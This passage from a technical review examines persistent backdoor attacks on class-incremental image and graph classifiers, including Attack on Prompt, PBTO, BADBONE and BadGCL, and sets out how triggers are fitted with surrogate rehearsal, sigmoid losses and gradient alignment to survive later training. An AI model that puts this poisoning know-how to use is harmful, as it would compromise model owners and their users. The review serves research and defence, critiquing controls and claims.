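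An ASR of 100% after one extension is therefore possible whether the reduction in the old logits is intact or has lost almost half its strength. A researcher could tell which by measuring how far adding the trigger to an image lowers the old logits, both at release and after every extension. This would also provide a baseline for measuring backdoor forgetting from release. ASRs can be compared only from the first extension onward, because the attack has no new class to target when the poisoned task ends.

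In this experiment, the attacker stopped acting before the owner's training began, which meets one condition for persistence that the tests with repeated poisoning did not. The attack is untargeted, so it doesn't conflict with the novelty claim in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*.

### Learners that don't use the released output layer

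In both tested methods, the owner keeps the output weights of the old classes and adds new ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the owner could defend against the backdoor by resetting the output layer before adding any classes. They did not test this defence, but they expect it to stop the neuron-level version, whose negative weights are in that layer. Resetting the layer would also discard part of what the model has learned about the old classes, which is a serious loss if the owner has no old images to retrain on.

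Some learners make the released output layer irrelevant anyway. *The Lie of the Average* (2025) counts classification by class means among the three main strategies for Class-IL with pre-trained models, and *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it the prevailing choice. The learner averages the features of each class's training images into a mean vector $\mu_c$ and assigns an input $x$ with features $f(x)$ to the class

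$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\; \frac{f(x)\cdot\mu_c}{\|f(x)\|\,\|\mu_c\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and ignores their lengths. No output weights appear in the formula, so the negative weights of the neuron-level attack have no effect. The trigger still changes the features, however, because it makes the chosen neuron more active. In an invented example with two features, the first is the poisoned neuron, and the trigger raises it from 1 to 9 on a picture of a guitar:

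| Class | Mean features | Similarity to guitar (1, 3) | Similarity to triggered guitar (9, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar | (1, 3) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Piano | (3, 1) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Violin (new) | (2, 2) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The trigger makes the classifier label the guitar as a piano, an old class, and violin gets no advantage from being new. The classifier picks the class whose images rely most on the poisoned neuron, so if that class had been guitar, the trigger would not have changed the prediction. With such a classifier, the attack might still cause some errors, but it would lose the mechanism that made it succeed after every extension in the experiments.

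The basic version is harder to predict because it may alter many features at once. It could still work if the trigger moved an image's features away from the means of all the old classes and closer to the mean of a new one, but the attacker did not train for that and could not have known where the new mean would be.

Other learners keep a trained output layer but compute its scores with cosine similarity, which always lies between −1 and 1. If the learner multiplies the similarity by 10 to get a logit, the lowest possible score is −10, so a guitar score of 8 cannot fall by 20. A smaller reduction might be enough to change the prediction when a new class scores almost as high.

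These are inferences from the formulas, since Jiang and colleagues tested neither kind of classifier. They believe their attacks carry over to other class-incremental methods, including iCaRL. But iCaRL classifies by class means, which is a particular reason to doubt their claim about it. An owner who wants to switch to class means needs some images of the old classes to compute them. The 2,000 that EEIL stores should be enough, but an owner who downloaded only the model would have none.

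### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning or a prompt

In newer attacks on pre-trained models, the owner's own training activates the backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the attacker poisons an image encoder, the part of a network that turns pictures into features, and suppresses the backdoor before release. Fine-tuning the whole encoder then restores it. *Dormant Backdoor* (2026) likewise reports that the gradient updates of ordinary fine-tuning gradually activate and strengthen the backdoor. If this continued over a series of tasks, further training would strengthen the backdoor rather than weaken it. Fine-tuning on one downstream dataset cannot show whether this happens, for the same reasons that the earlier test with Swedish traffic signs could not.

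*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies owners who leave the pre-trained network, or backbone, unchanged. They instead learn a visual prompt, here a border of pixels around the picture, that steers the backbone towards a new task. The backbone still has outputs only for its original thousand classes, so the owners assign one of these outputs to each new class and ignore the rest.

The attacker supplies the backbone but has no influence on the prompt. While poisoning the backbone, they use images similar to the owner's to simulate the owner's prompt learning. The backdoor works only when a learned prompt and the trigger are both present. In *Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning*, the attacker is instead a malicious data supplier who does not modify the backbone.

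On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet50 backbone, the targeted attack had an ASR of 98.7%. Yang and colleagues also tested the trigger on a clean backbone with its own prompt, a control missing from the study by Jiang and colleagues, and the ASR was 12.4%. The backdoored backbone had a clean accuracy of 91% on the owner's task, compared with 52% for the clean one, because the attacker had trained it on similar images. An owner comparing the two would have had good reason to prefer the backdoored backbone, although its accuracy on the original thousand classes had fallen from 76% to 72%.

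The attack's success depends on how well the attacker's images match the owner's. When Yang and colleagues poisoned ResNet18 with STL-10, a different collection of everyday photographs, the untargeted version made the owner's model misclassify 75% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92% when they used images from CIFAR-10 itself. The clean model already misclassified 51%. The targeted version was much less affected, with an ASR of 97.6% with STL-10.

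Photographs of faces gave an ASR of 79%, but the clean accuracy was 11.5%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A model that assigned most pictures to the attacker's class, with or without the trigger, would produce similar figures, so this ASR is poor evidence of a backdoor.

Yang and colleagues did not test Class-IL. In their experiments, each model owner trained on ten classes at once and added none afterwards. In a longer sequence of tasks, the frozen backbone would help the attacker, because later training could not change the weights that hold the backdoor. If the owner learned a separate prompt for each task and kept the old ones unchanged, the first task's backdoor should still work whenever the system selects that task's prompt. In Class-IL, though, the trigger might also change which prompt the system selects.

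An owner might instead relearn one prompt for all the classes so far. The backdoor survived a change in the prompt's shape, with an ASR of 97% when the owner used a patch instead of a border, but the ten classes stayed the same. An eleventh class would use an output that the owner had previously ignored. The attacker trained the backbone to rank the target class above the other nine on triggered images, but that training may not have ranked it above the eleventh. Yang and colleagues also say that the attack may work less well if the owner departs from the expected assignment of outputs to classes, and the owner has to extend that assignment whenever they add classes.

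## Can a trigger be designed to outlast future updates?

An attacker who cannot see the owner's later training can still rehearse it. They train a surrogate model on one task after another and look for a trigger that works at every stage. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ are the surrogate's weights at those stages, $\delta$ is the trigger and $c$ is the attacker's class, the search in its simplest form is

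$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_{\theta_k}(x+\delta),\,c\big)$$

where the loss $L$ is low when the surrogate assigns the triggered image $x+\delta$ to class $c$. In an invented example, trigger A puts "piano" 9 points ahead of every other class at the first stage and 3 points ahead at the second, but leaves it 2 points behind at the third. Trigger B gives leads of 4, 4 and 3. An attacker who checks only the first stage will choose A and lose the backdoor.

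The simulated weights do not include the victim's real ones, so the method works only if the surrogate changes roughly as the victim will. Two recent attacks depend on this similarity. One targets learners that keep a pre-trained network frozen, and the other, PBTO, is claimed to work in Class-IL more generally.

### One supplier among many

*Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) studies the case described earlier, in which a model's owner collects data from several suppliers. The attacker supplies all the images of one class, say pianos, and wants the model to classify any image with the trigger as a piano, including images of classes added later. The attacker can alter at most 25 of their own images and cannot change any labels, so each poisoned image still shows a piano. They see neither the victim's model nor the other suppliers' data. The setting is explicitly Class-IL, and the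 attacker does nothing after the poisoned task.

The attacked methods freeze a vision transformer, a type of image network, and train only prompts and an output layer. In L2P ("learning to prompt"), the earliest of these methods, each prompt has a vector called a key. The frozen network turns an image into a query vector, and L2P selects the prompts whose keys have the highest cosine similarity to that query, then feeds them into the network along with the image.

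This design gives the attacker an unusual advantage. The network that computes the query never changes, so a given image with the trigger produces the same query after twenty tasks as after one. The backdoor can still fade if the keys, prompts or output layer drift.

One of three problems Nguyen and colleagues set out to solve is that the attacker has only pictures of pianos, while the trigger must also work on pictures of guitars and violins. They address this by influencing which prompts the learner selects. If the trigger makes the learner select the same few prompts for any picture, and those prompts lead it to answer "piano", the picture's content matters much less. The attacker can therefore prepare the trigger with unrelated public images. In one test, the key of prompt 2 was on average the most similar key to triggered pictures and the least similar to clean ones.

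The second problem is that a trigger fitted to a fixed surrogate tends to weaken with further training. Nguyen and colleagues alternate between training the surrogate on new data and refitting the trigger, so the trigger is adjusted as the surrogate changes. The formula above instead covers all the stages at once.

The third problem is that a trigger fitted to a surrogate may become adversarial noise, a pattern that fools even an unpoisoned model. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the usual softmax loss, which favors triggers that push the target class's logit far above all others. Suppose a learner has 200 classes, and the target has a logit of 5 while every other class has a logit of 0. Softmax gives the target a probability of only 43%, because the 199 other classes add up, so the search continues to strengthen the trigger. A sigmoid, which converts each logit to a probability separately,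 already gives the target 99.3%, so a stronger trigger would barely reduce the loss. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a sigmoid-based loss to limit the trigger's strength.

### Results after 5, 10 and 20 tasks

The main experiments used ImageNet-R, whose 200 classes include drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The researchers divided the classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and chose a target class from the first task. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over images from all the tasks. PGP is an update rule that reduces interference between tasks.

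| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| L2P with PGP | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| DualPrompt | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| DualPrompt with PGP | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2 | 96.6 | 71.3 |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an unpoisoned learner's in every case. The ASR averages also include images from classes that arrived after the attack, the hard case in the earlier example of triggered violins, so they could not be near 99% if the trigger worked only on the first task's classes.

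Drift in the prompts and the output layer is a more likely cause of the fall for CODA-Prompt than competition from new classes. All three versions end with the same 200 classes, and the number arriving after the poisoned task rises only from 160 with 5 tasks to 190 with 20, while the number of training rounds after the attack rises from 4 to 19. Nguyen and colleagues point out that CODA-Prompt combines all its prompts with different weights instead of selecting a few, so clean prompts still influence a triggered picture. That may be why drift hurts the attack more on CODA-Prompt, though the attack still had an ASR of 98% there after 5 tasks.

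L2P showed almost no forgetting of the backdoor. The ASR was 99.9% when the target class belonged to the last of ten tasks, so that no training followed the poisoning, and 99.6% when it belonged to the first. The comparison is rough because the target classes differ, but training on nine later clean tasks apparently lowered the ASR by less than half a percentage point.

It is harder to say how much the rehearsal contributed. Nguyen and colleagues compared their attack with Narcissus, which also poisons a single class without changing labels but fits its trigger to a fixed surrogate. On CUB200, a dataset of 200 bird species split into five tasks, Narcissus had an ASR of about 14% against L2P and 43% against DualPrompt, while their own attack exceeded 99.9% against both. Narcissus was strong during the first task and then declined sharply, which is consistent with a lack of preparation for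 later updates. But Narcissus also used the softmax loss, and its trigger did not get the extra fitting that came with each round of rehearsal. Moreover, adding rounds of rehearsal did not consistently raise the ASR. The experiments show that the full attack lasts much longer than Narcissus, but they do not isolate the simulation of future training as the reason.

The trigger was also three times as strong in the tests as in the poisoned images. An attacker can amplify a trigger this way, so the ASR is a fair measure of the danger, but it is less sensitive to fading. If the trigger's effect grew in proportion to its strength, later training could halve the network's response and the amplified trigger would still have 1.5 times its original effect. Testing the trigger at its original strength after every task would reveal a decline that tests with the amplified trigger can miss.

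The backdoor also seems to depend heavily on the output layer, even though its design focuses on prompts. When the owner fine-tuned a ten-task L2P learner on 1,200 stored clean images, the ASR was still 97% after twenty passes through the data. Feature shift tuning, a defence that resets the output layer before retraining it, brought the ASR to zero but reduced clean accuracy from about 62% to between 54% and 57%.

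### How good does the rehearsal have to be?

The attacker in these experiments had no access to the victim's model but guessed much of it correctly. The surrogate was an L2P learner and used the same pre-trained network as five of the six victims. The sixth, HiDe-Prompt, used a different network, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this mismatch lowered its ASR, though only by about five points with ten tasks. HiDe-Prompt also differs from L2P in other ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of a wrong guess about the network. Running L2P on several pre-trained networks while the attacker kept the same surrogate would test that effect directly.

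The assumption is defensible in practice because owners tend to choose from a fairly small number of popular pre-trained networks, and an attacker could prepare for the most common one. It is still stronger than "no access to the model" suggests, because nearly all of a prompt-based learner's weights are in the frozen network.

The attack needed much less similarity between the surrogate's images and the victim's. When the victim learned bird species, a surrogate trained mainly on CIFAR-100, which has no bird classes, gave attack success rates of at least 99.95% on all four learners tested. Using Tiny-ImageNet instead worked equally well. The attacker had real images of one bird species, their own class, but the result still supports the idea that a trigger aimed at prompt selection can transfer to unfamiliar data.

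These averages can hide poor results on the worst future class. Suppose the backdoor's target is "piano", the attacker rehearses with saxophones and violins, and the owner then adds harpsichords. A harpsichord looks much more like a piano than those instruments do, so its output unit may respond to the features that the backdoor uses for "piano". The trigger could fail on most harpsichords without noticeably changing an ASR averaged over 200 classes. To measure dependence on the proxy tasks, a researcher would keep the trigger fixed and vary how closely later classes resemble the target.

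None of the tests covered an owner who trains the transformer itself. The query would then no longer be fixed, and the trigger might select different prompts after each task. The results therefore support persistence in learners with a frozen backbone, but don't show whether a trigger persists when the whole network is updated.

### Does the trigger need the poison?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model misclassify many different images without tampering with the model's training. Its attack success rate can be the same as a backdoor's. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models that learn from other models, distinguishes the two by requiring that a backdoor's trigger should not strongly affect an unpoisoned model. It also warns that attacks based on surrogate models tend to produce triggers resembling universal perturbations, and that studies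 of these attacks may not test the triggers on unpoisoned models.

The test needs a second learner that goes through the same tasks without the poison. Researchers put the trigger on its test images and count how many it assigns to the attacker's class. Nguyen and colleagues did this for triggers made with the softmax loss and with their sigmoid-based replacement. These are the ASRs on unpoisoned learners, in per cent:

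| Unpoisoned learner | Tasks | Softmax trigger | Sigmoid trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 10 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| DualPrompt | 5 | 34.2 | 0.0 |
| DualPrompt | 10 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| DualPrompt | 20 | 96.9 | 0.0 |

With 20 tasks, the softmax trigger sent 97% of images to the attacker's class in an unpoisoned DualPrompt learner, slightly more than the 96% the finished attack achieved in the poisoned one. Without this control, a researcher could easily have mistaken the softmax trigger's effect for a backdoor that survives nineteen clean tasks.

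The unpoisoned rate varied from 34% to 97% for the same type of learner, so a single test on the first model is not enough. If $A_t^{\text{poisoned}}$ and $A_t^{\text{clean}}$ are the ASRs of the two learners after task $t$, the poison's contribution is

$$B_t = A_t^{\text{poisoned}} - A_t^{\text{clean}}$$

A persistent backdoor should keep $B_t$ high. But if $A_t^{\text{clean}}$ is already 97%, $B_t$ can exceed it by at most 3 points, which leaves almost no room to detect a backdoor.

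The sigmoid trigger passes this test, and the attack's dependence on poisoned images supports that result. With L2P on ten tasks, the attack success rate was zero without poisoned images, about 92% with five and 99.6% with 25. A pattern that worked as adversarial noise would not need those images.

The zeros are still a little odd. An unpoisoned L2P learner gets about 38% of these images wrong. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other 199 classes, the target would receive about 0.2% of all images by accident. But to the precision reported, the target class was never among L2P's five highest-scoring classes on any triggered image. The trigger therefore seems to push an unpoisoned learner away from the target, perhaps towards some other class. Nguyen and colleagues fitted the trigger to push a surrogate trained on clean data towards the target, and they do not explain the reversal.

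*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searched backdoored models for perturbations that lead to the attacker's class and often found them. Even with a clean-model control, such a perturbation might be an arbitrary adversarial example rather than one that works like the original trigger. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare the features inside the network as well as its final predictions.

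### Perturbations that last without a backdoor

Most adversarial perturbations fade in Class-IL, but some last long enough that the control is still needed after a few tasks. Liu and colleagues found that one typical attack kept its success rate above 20% for no more than 30 added classes. They also designed perturbations, which they call SAE, that last much longer.

In SAE, the attacker has the victim's first model and the names of all the classes it will ever learn, but cannot touch the training data. SAE creates a perturbation by combining the first model's gradients with CLIP, a public network that matches images to text. CLIP steers the perturbation towards the meaning of the target class, such as "skyscraper", and away from the other classes. The attacker then adds the same perturbation to every test image.

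Liu and colleagues tested nine Class-IL methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, each divided into ten tasks of ten classes. Averaged over all ten stages, SAE sent 50% of images to the target class on CIFAR-100 and 30% on ImageNet-100. These averages include the first model, which the attacker used to make the perturbation. Excluding that model lowers the combined average for the two datasets from 40% to 35%, which implies a starting rate of about 80%. The perturbations therefore lost much of their strength after the first stage, but still sent about a third of images to the target class on average.

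SAE probably lasts because its perturbations contain features of the target class. For example, a model that must keep recognising skyscrapers will preserve its response to skyscraper-like features, including any the attacker added. The ablation results fit this explanation. Using the first model's gradients alone gave an average of 22% on CIFAR-100, and adding the CLIP-based module raised it to 43%.

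A backdoor trigger fitted to many future states of the model might also end up imitating the natural features of the target class, since these are among the few things every later model must recognise. Such a trigger would survive updates, but the poisoned images might contribute very little to its success. The sigmoid loss does not necessarily prevent this, because SAE also uses a binary cross-entropy loss and its perturbations work on unpoisoned models.

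Success depends heavily on the target class. Averaged over five learners on CIFAR-100, SAE succeeded on 87% of images with "bicycle" as the target but only 18% with "cloud". Liu and colleagues write that the average exceeded 50% for every target, but in their results it did so for only five of the ten. Testing a single target could therefore make a perturbation or a backdoor look much more durable than it usually is.

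A lasting perturbation can harm the model's owner as much as a backdoor, but it needs a different remedy, because dropping a malicious supplier does not stop an attack that never used the training data. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist perturbed inputs, reduced SAE's success on an iCaRL learner from 71% to 41% when "skyscraper" was the target. It also lowered that learner's clean accuracy by 14 points.

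### Stable functions and moving weights

PBTO, the attack introduced by *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, follows the formula at the start of this section more closely. The attacker trains a surrogate model on proxy tasks, records the path its weights take, and looks for one trigger that leads to the target class at every point on that path. The attacker also ties the trigger's internal representation to the shallow layers, those nearest the input, then adds a small number of manipulated examples to the victim's early training data.

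The Latent Task Backdoor relies on individual neurons staying stable, while PBTO relies on subspaces in shallow layers. A subspace here is a set of directions in the layer's activations. PBTO rests on the claim that some of these directions keep carrying the same information while the weights around them change. The abstract reports a high final ASR on every benchmark but gives no numbers, so the size of PBTO's advantage over earlier attacks remains unclear.

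The claim seems at first to conflict with measurements by Guo and colleagues. In their small Split MNIST network, five of six learners changed earlier layers more. Only EWC followed the pattern they had expected, in which early layers change least because they usually detect simple features, such as edges, that new classes can share. They suggest that early features may be more sensitive to the data in a new task.

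Both findings can be true, because a layer can change its weights without changing its response to the trigger. Let $W$ be a layer's weights before an update and $W+\Delta W$ the weights afterwards. If the layer receives the image directly, the signal that the trigger adds to its neurons' sums after the update is

$$(W+\Delta W)(x+\delta) - (W+\Delta W)x = W\delta + \Delta W\,\delta$$

The term $W\delta$ is the signal the trigger added before the update, so the trigger keeps its effect on this layer whenever $\Delta W\,\delta$ is close to zero, even if $\Delta W$ is large in other directions.

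MNIST's handwritten digits are an extreme case because the corners of the images are nearly always black. If black has the value zero, the gradient for a first-layer weight attached to a corner pixel is also zero, since it is proportional to the pixel's value. Ordinary training on new digits then changes the weights attached to pixels in the middle of the image but not those attached to the corners. A measurement of the whole layer would show a large change, yet a patch in the corner would still send the same signal into it.

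Guo and colleagues' measure of change may also exaggerate the difference between layers. They measured each layer's change as the length of a vector of changes, which tends to grow with the number of the layer's inputs. If the first layer takes the digit's 784 pixels directly and each later layer takes input from 400 neurons, the same typical change per input gives a value about 1.4 times as large in the first layer. This could explain part of the pattern, but not the result for A-GEM, where the second layer changed most.

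The difference between weights and function can thus resolve the contradiction, but it may not explain PBTO's results, because the networks may also differ. A small fully connected network trained on digits is a poor guide to the early layers of a deep network trained on photographs. Researchers could settle the point by measuring, in the same network after each task, how far each layer's weights have moved and how far the trigger still shifts that layer's activations in their original direction.

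PodNet provides some indirect evidence. This learner penalises changes to the outputs of intermediate layers, so it helps preserve what the whole network computes while still allowing the weights to change. The table shows the percentage of images that two perturbations sent to the target class, averaged over the ten stages and ten targets in the study by Liu and colleagues. MIFGSM is an older attack that fits the perturbation only to the first model's gradients.

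| Learner | CIFAR-100, SAE | CIFAR-100, MIFGSM | ImageNet-100, SAE | ImageNet-100, MIFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Replay | 38 | 13 | 19 | 9 |
| iCaRL | 36 | 18 | 22 | 11 |
| PodNet | 85 | 44 | 84 | 68 |

PodNet had the highest rate of the nine learners in all four columns. Better retention of the classes does not explain this, since its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 56%, below that of replay and iCaRL. iCaRL also uses distillation but applies it to the final outputs, and perturbations lasted far less well there. Preserving intermediate function therefore seems to preserve the effect of a fixed pattern, even one designed without regard to future updates. These are perturbations rather than backdoors, and PodNet protects more than the shallow layers, so the evidence supports the general idea behind PBTO but not its specific claim about which layers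 are stable.

Even with a stable shallow layer, a backdoor lasts only if the layers above it still map the trigger's signal to evidence for the target class and the output layer ranks that class above every new one. PBTO searches over many surrogate states, presumably to find a trigger that also meets these conditions.

The surrogate also has to share the relevant directions with the victim. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task with differently arranged features, so a direction that stays stable in the surrogate may be irrelevant in the victim. The attack might still work if the poisoned examples teach the victim to respond to the trigger, or if both networks start from the same pre-trained weights. An experiment on PBTO should therefore vary the victim's starting weights and architecture, and repeat the clean-model control for each. That control is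 especially important because a trigger that makes an unpoisoned surrogate predict the target class at every stage is, by definition, an adversarial perturbation for that surrogate.

### Was PBTO the first?

The PBTO paper calls its attack the first persistent and targeted backdoor attack in Class-IL, but *Attack on Prompt* appears to have met that description earlier. Nguyen and colleagues published it at AAAI in April 2025, more than a year before PBTO appeared at ICML 2026. Their attacker chose a single target class, the learner had no task identity at test time, and clean tasks followed the poisoned one. Most of the final ASRs were above 90%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues say that earlier backdoor attacks on continual learners were mostly untargeted and typically tested in Task-IL or Domain-IL.

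A narrower claim may still be correct. Nguyen and colleagues attacked only prompt-based learners, whose backbone stays frozen, so their trigger never had to survive changes to the network's main weights. If PBTO works on learners that retrain those weights, and an unpoisoned learner ignores its trigger, it would be the first of the two attacks to solve the harder problem of surviving such changes. But "in Class-IL" covers both kinds of learner, and under that broader claim *Attack on Prompt* came first.

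## Can methods against forgetting preserve the backdoor too?

Continual learning is an obstacle for most attackers because further training weakens the backdoor they planted. But in their work on BadGCL, Li and colleagues argue that a learner that protects what it knows about the first task may also protect a backdoor from that task, provided that both depend on the weights in the same way. They call this the "persistence paradox". It would mean that better protection against forgetting makes a model more vulnerable, much as Zhong and colleagues predicted.

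### When two gradients agree

The underlying argument is older than BadGCL. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out what a step of clean training does to a backdoor in a language model that someone has downloaded. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean loss, $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor loss and $\eta$ the step size. Clean training changes the weights by $-\eta g_c$, so the backdoor loss changes by about

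$$-\eta\; g_b\cdot g_c$$

If the product $g_b\cdot g_c$ is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, clean training weakens it.

Take an invented network with two weights. Its first task is to tell pianos from guitars, and the clean gradient is (3, 1). The owner later adds violins, and the gradient for learning them is (1, −3). The table shows roughly how much one step with $\eta = 0.1$ changes each loss:

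| Loss | Gradient | After a step on pianos and guitars | After a step on violins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, pianos and guitars | (3, 1) | −1.0 | 0 |
| Backdoor with trigger A | (−2, 1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Backdoor with trigger B | (1, 2) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Backdoor with trigger C | (6, 2) | −2.0 | 0 |

More training on pianos and guitars weakens trigger A and strengthens B and C, as the formula predicts. The step on violins doesn't harm the old classes, so a learner such as A-GEM would allow it, yet it weakens trigger B just as much as A. It doesn't weaken trigger C, because C's gradient points in the same direction as the clean one. Partial agreement with the clean gradient therefore helps the attacker when the owner keeps training on the old classes, for example through replay, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will survive steps that help only the new classes.

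### A trigger made of extra nodes

A graph network classifies nodes, such as the papers in a citation network, using their features and their links to other nodes. Each layer combines every node's representation with those of its neighbours, a step called message passing.

BadGCL's trigger is a small group of artificial nodes that the attacker links to the node they want misclassified. In a citation network, these might be a few fake papers connected to a real one. Message passing carries the artificial nodes' features into the real node's representation. To choose the trigger, the attacker trains a clean network on the first task and looks for artificial nodes whose backdoor gradient resembles the clean gradient. They also favour triggers that shift the real node's representation in a similar way at every layer. The attacker then trains the network on clean and triggered nodes together and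 takes no further part in training.

BadGCL relies on the attacker fully controlling the first task and having the knowledge of the learner mentioned earlier, so the attacker in effect gives the owner a finished first-task model. The attack doesn't simulate the learner's later updates, so it may work with less knowledge than Li and colleagues give the attacker. Altering the graph is harder to avoid, because the attacker has to attach nodes both during training and whenever they use the backdoor.

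### Eight ordinary attacks over 35 tasks

Li and colleagues first tested eight existing graph attacks on CoraFull, a citation network they divided into 35 tasks of two classes each. Every attack poisoned only the first task, and the ASR started close to 100% and declined as the tasks accumulated. When the learner was PDGNNs, which replays compressed summaries of old nodes and their surroundings, the final ASR was about 3% in Class-IL and 50% to 55% in Task-IL. The Task-IL figures may not indicate any surviving backdoor, since guessing between two classes would also give about 50%.

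These attacks also lowered the learner's final clean accuracy in Class-IL from 78% to between 14% and 19%. Part of the decay may be due to this damage rather than the ordinary effect of learning new classes.

### BadGCL in Class-IL

BadGCL did far better. Besides CoraFull, the tests used OGB-Arxiv (another citation network), Reddit (a network of posts) and OGB-Products (Amazon products that people buy together). CaT-CGL is a second replay learner, which condenses each old task into a small synthetic summary. The table gives final figures in per cent, with the clean accuracy of an unpoisoned learner in brackets:

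| Dataset | Tasks | PDGNNs, ASR | PDGNNs, clean accuracy | CaT-CGL, ASR | CaT-CGL, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull | 35 | 98.7 | 78 (78) | 95.9 | 66 (67) |
| OGB-Arxiv | 20 | 95.7 | 52 (52) | 99.3 | 46 (46) |
| Reddit | 20 | 95.5 | 95 (95) | 99.9 | 93 (95) |
| OGB-Products | 23 | 95.3 | 63 (64) | 94.2 | 57 (60) |

The attacker had stopped acting, clean accuracy fell by less than three points, and the backdoor lost at most six points of ASR after the first task. By these measures, the backdoor persisted in the full sense. The result also didn't depend on one particular first task. When Li and colleagues shuffled the Reddit sequence ten times, which varied the poisoned task, the ASR with PDGNNs still averaged 93%.

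However, they measured the ASR only on triggered nodes from the first task. On CoraFull, the trigger made the network choose one old class over another old class and 68 later ones. Nobody tested whether it also worked on nodes from those later classes, the harder case in the earlier example of triggered violins.

### BadGCL in Task-IL

The Task-IL experiments included a third learner, SSRM, which stores no old examples and instead limits how much the network's representations change. The final ASR, in per cent, was:

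| Dataset | PDGNNs | CaT-CGL | SSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull | 99.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| OGB-Arxiv | 99.0 | 99.8 | 96.5 |
| Reddit | 98.2 | 99.9 | 97.3 |
| OGB-Products | 96.7 | 95.2 | 95.7 |

With PDGNNs and CaT-CGL, the ASR averaged only 1.4 points higher in Task-IL than in Class-IL, and was at most 3.4 points higher. Competition from new classes therefore seems to have weakened the attack very little. The comparison is approximate because Li and colleagues gave gradient agreement more weight when preparing the Class-IL attacks, so the two sets of results come from different networks.

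### Was it the gradients?

Gradient agreement could explain these results, but so could replay, since both Class-IL learners in the tables replay information about the first task. Li and colleagues don't say whether triggered nodes could enter the replay memory. If they could, the learner may have been re-injecting the backdoor, as DGR did when it learned to generate the trigger. The SSRM results count against the replay explanation, since SSRM replays nothing, but they cover only Task-IL.

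Another experiment has a similar ambiguity. Li and colleagues replaced the fifth, tenth or fifteenth task on OGB-Arxiv with the first one, and the ASR rose each time. If the repeated task contained only clean nodes, this would be strong evidence for the argument, because ordinary training on the old classes would have strengthened the backdoor. Li and colleagues describe the repetition as benign, but they also say that the "poisoned first task" returned, which could mean that the repeated task included the poisoned nodes.

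The most direct evidence that gradient alignment helps the backdoor persist comes from removing it from the attack. On OGB-Products with PDGNNs, persistence then became weak. Giving alignment too much weight also weakened the attack, because the trigger was less effective to begin with. The test covered only one dataset and one learner.

The backdoor also persisted when the learners forgot some of the clean knowledge that supposedly protected it. On OGB-Arxiv in Class-IL, the poisoned learners lost about 13 points of accuracy on old tasks, while the ASR fell by four points with PDGNNs and by less than one with CaT-CGL. The learners may have forgotten less of the first task than of the average old task. If not, something besides the protection of clean knowledge must have helped preserve the backdoor, perhaps a strong trigger.

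### A separate set of parameters for each task

A backdoor can also persist because the owner never changes the parameters that hold it. *Replay-and-Forget-Free Graph Class-Incremental Learning* (Niu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TPP, a learner that trains a graph network on the first task and then freezes it. Each task gets its own prompt and small classifier, which TPP never updates afterwards.

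BadGCL's ASR against TPP was 100% on every dataset in both settings, with no backdoor forgetting. Li and colleagues explain that later tasks can't overwrite the component that learned the backdoor, which makes persistence "almost deterministic". By the same reasoning, any backdoor that works at the end of the first task should last just as long, including one with an ordinary trigger, so this result provides little evidence about whether aligned gradients help.

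TPP's Class-IL result is also a Task-IL result in practice. Before classifying, TPP predicts which task the test data belong to and then considers only that task's classes. New classes therefore never compete with the attacker's class, as long as the trigger doesn't disturb the task prediction. Niu and colleagues report that this prediction was correct every time on the same four datasets, and they acknowledge that it turns the Class-IL problem into a Task-IL one. Without it, TPP's accuracy fell to 3% or less.

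Predicting the task perfectly is easier here than it would be for single images. TPP smooths the features of all the test nodes from a task over the graph, averages them, and picks the stored task with the nearest average. A trigger on a few nodes would barely change this average. A system that had to infer the task from one image would have much less information, and the trigger would be part of that image.

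TPP gives an attacker who controls the first task another advantage, because that attacker also supplies the frozen network that all later tasks use. The experiments measured the backdoor only on the first task, so they don't show whether the owner's later prompts and classifiers would inherit any of the backdoor's effects.

### What the theoretical bound assumes

Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the backdoor loss after later training. In simplified notation, it is

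$$L_b(\theta_t) \le L_b(\theta_1) + \delta + M\sum_i\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert + \beta\sum_i\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_1$ are the weights at the end of the poisoned task, $\delta$ is the rise in clean loss that the learner allows, and $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change in the weights at later update $i$. The factor $M$ accounts for the mismatch between the clean and backdoor gradients, and $\beta$ bounds how quickly gradients change as the weights move.

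The limit is useful only if the later updates are small in total. Li and colleagues say that methods against forgetting keep them small, but their formal assumption restricts only weight changes that would raise the first task's clean loss. The violin step in the earlier example fully satisfies that assumption and still weakens trigger B. A learner that uses replay can also change its weights a lot and still recognize its old classes.

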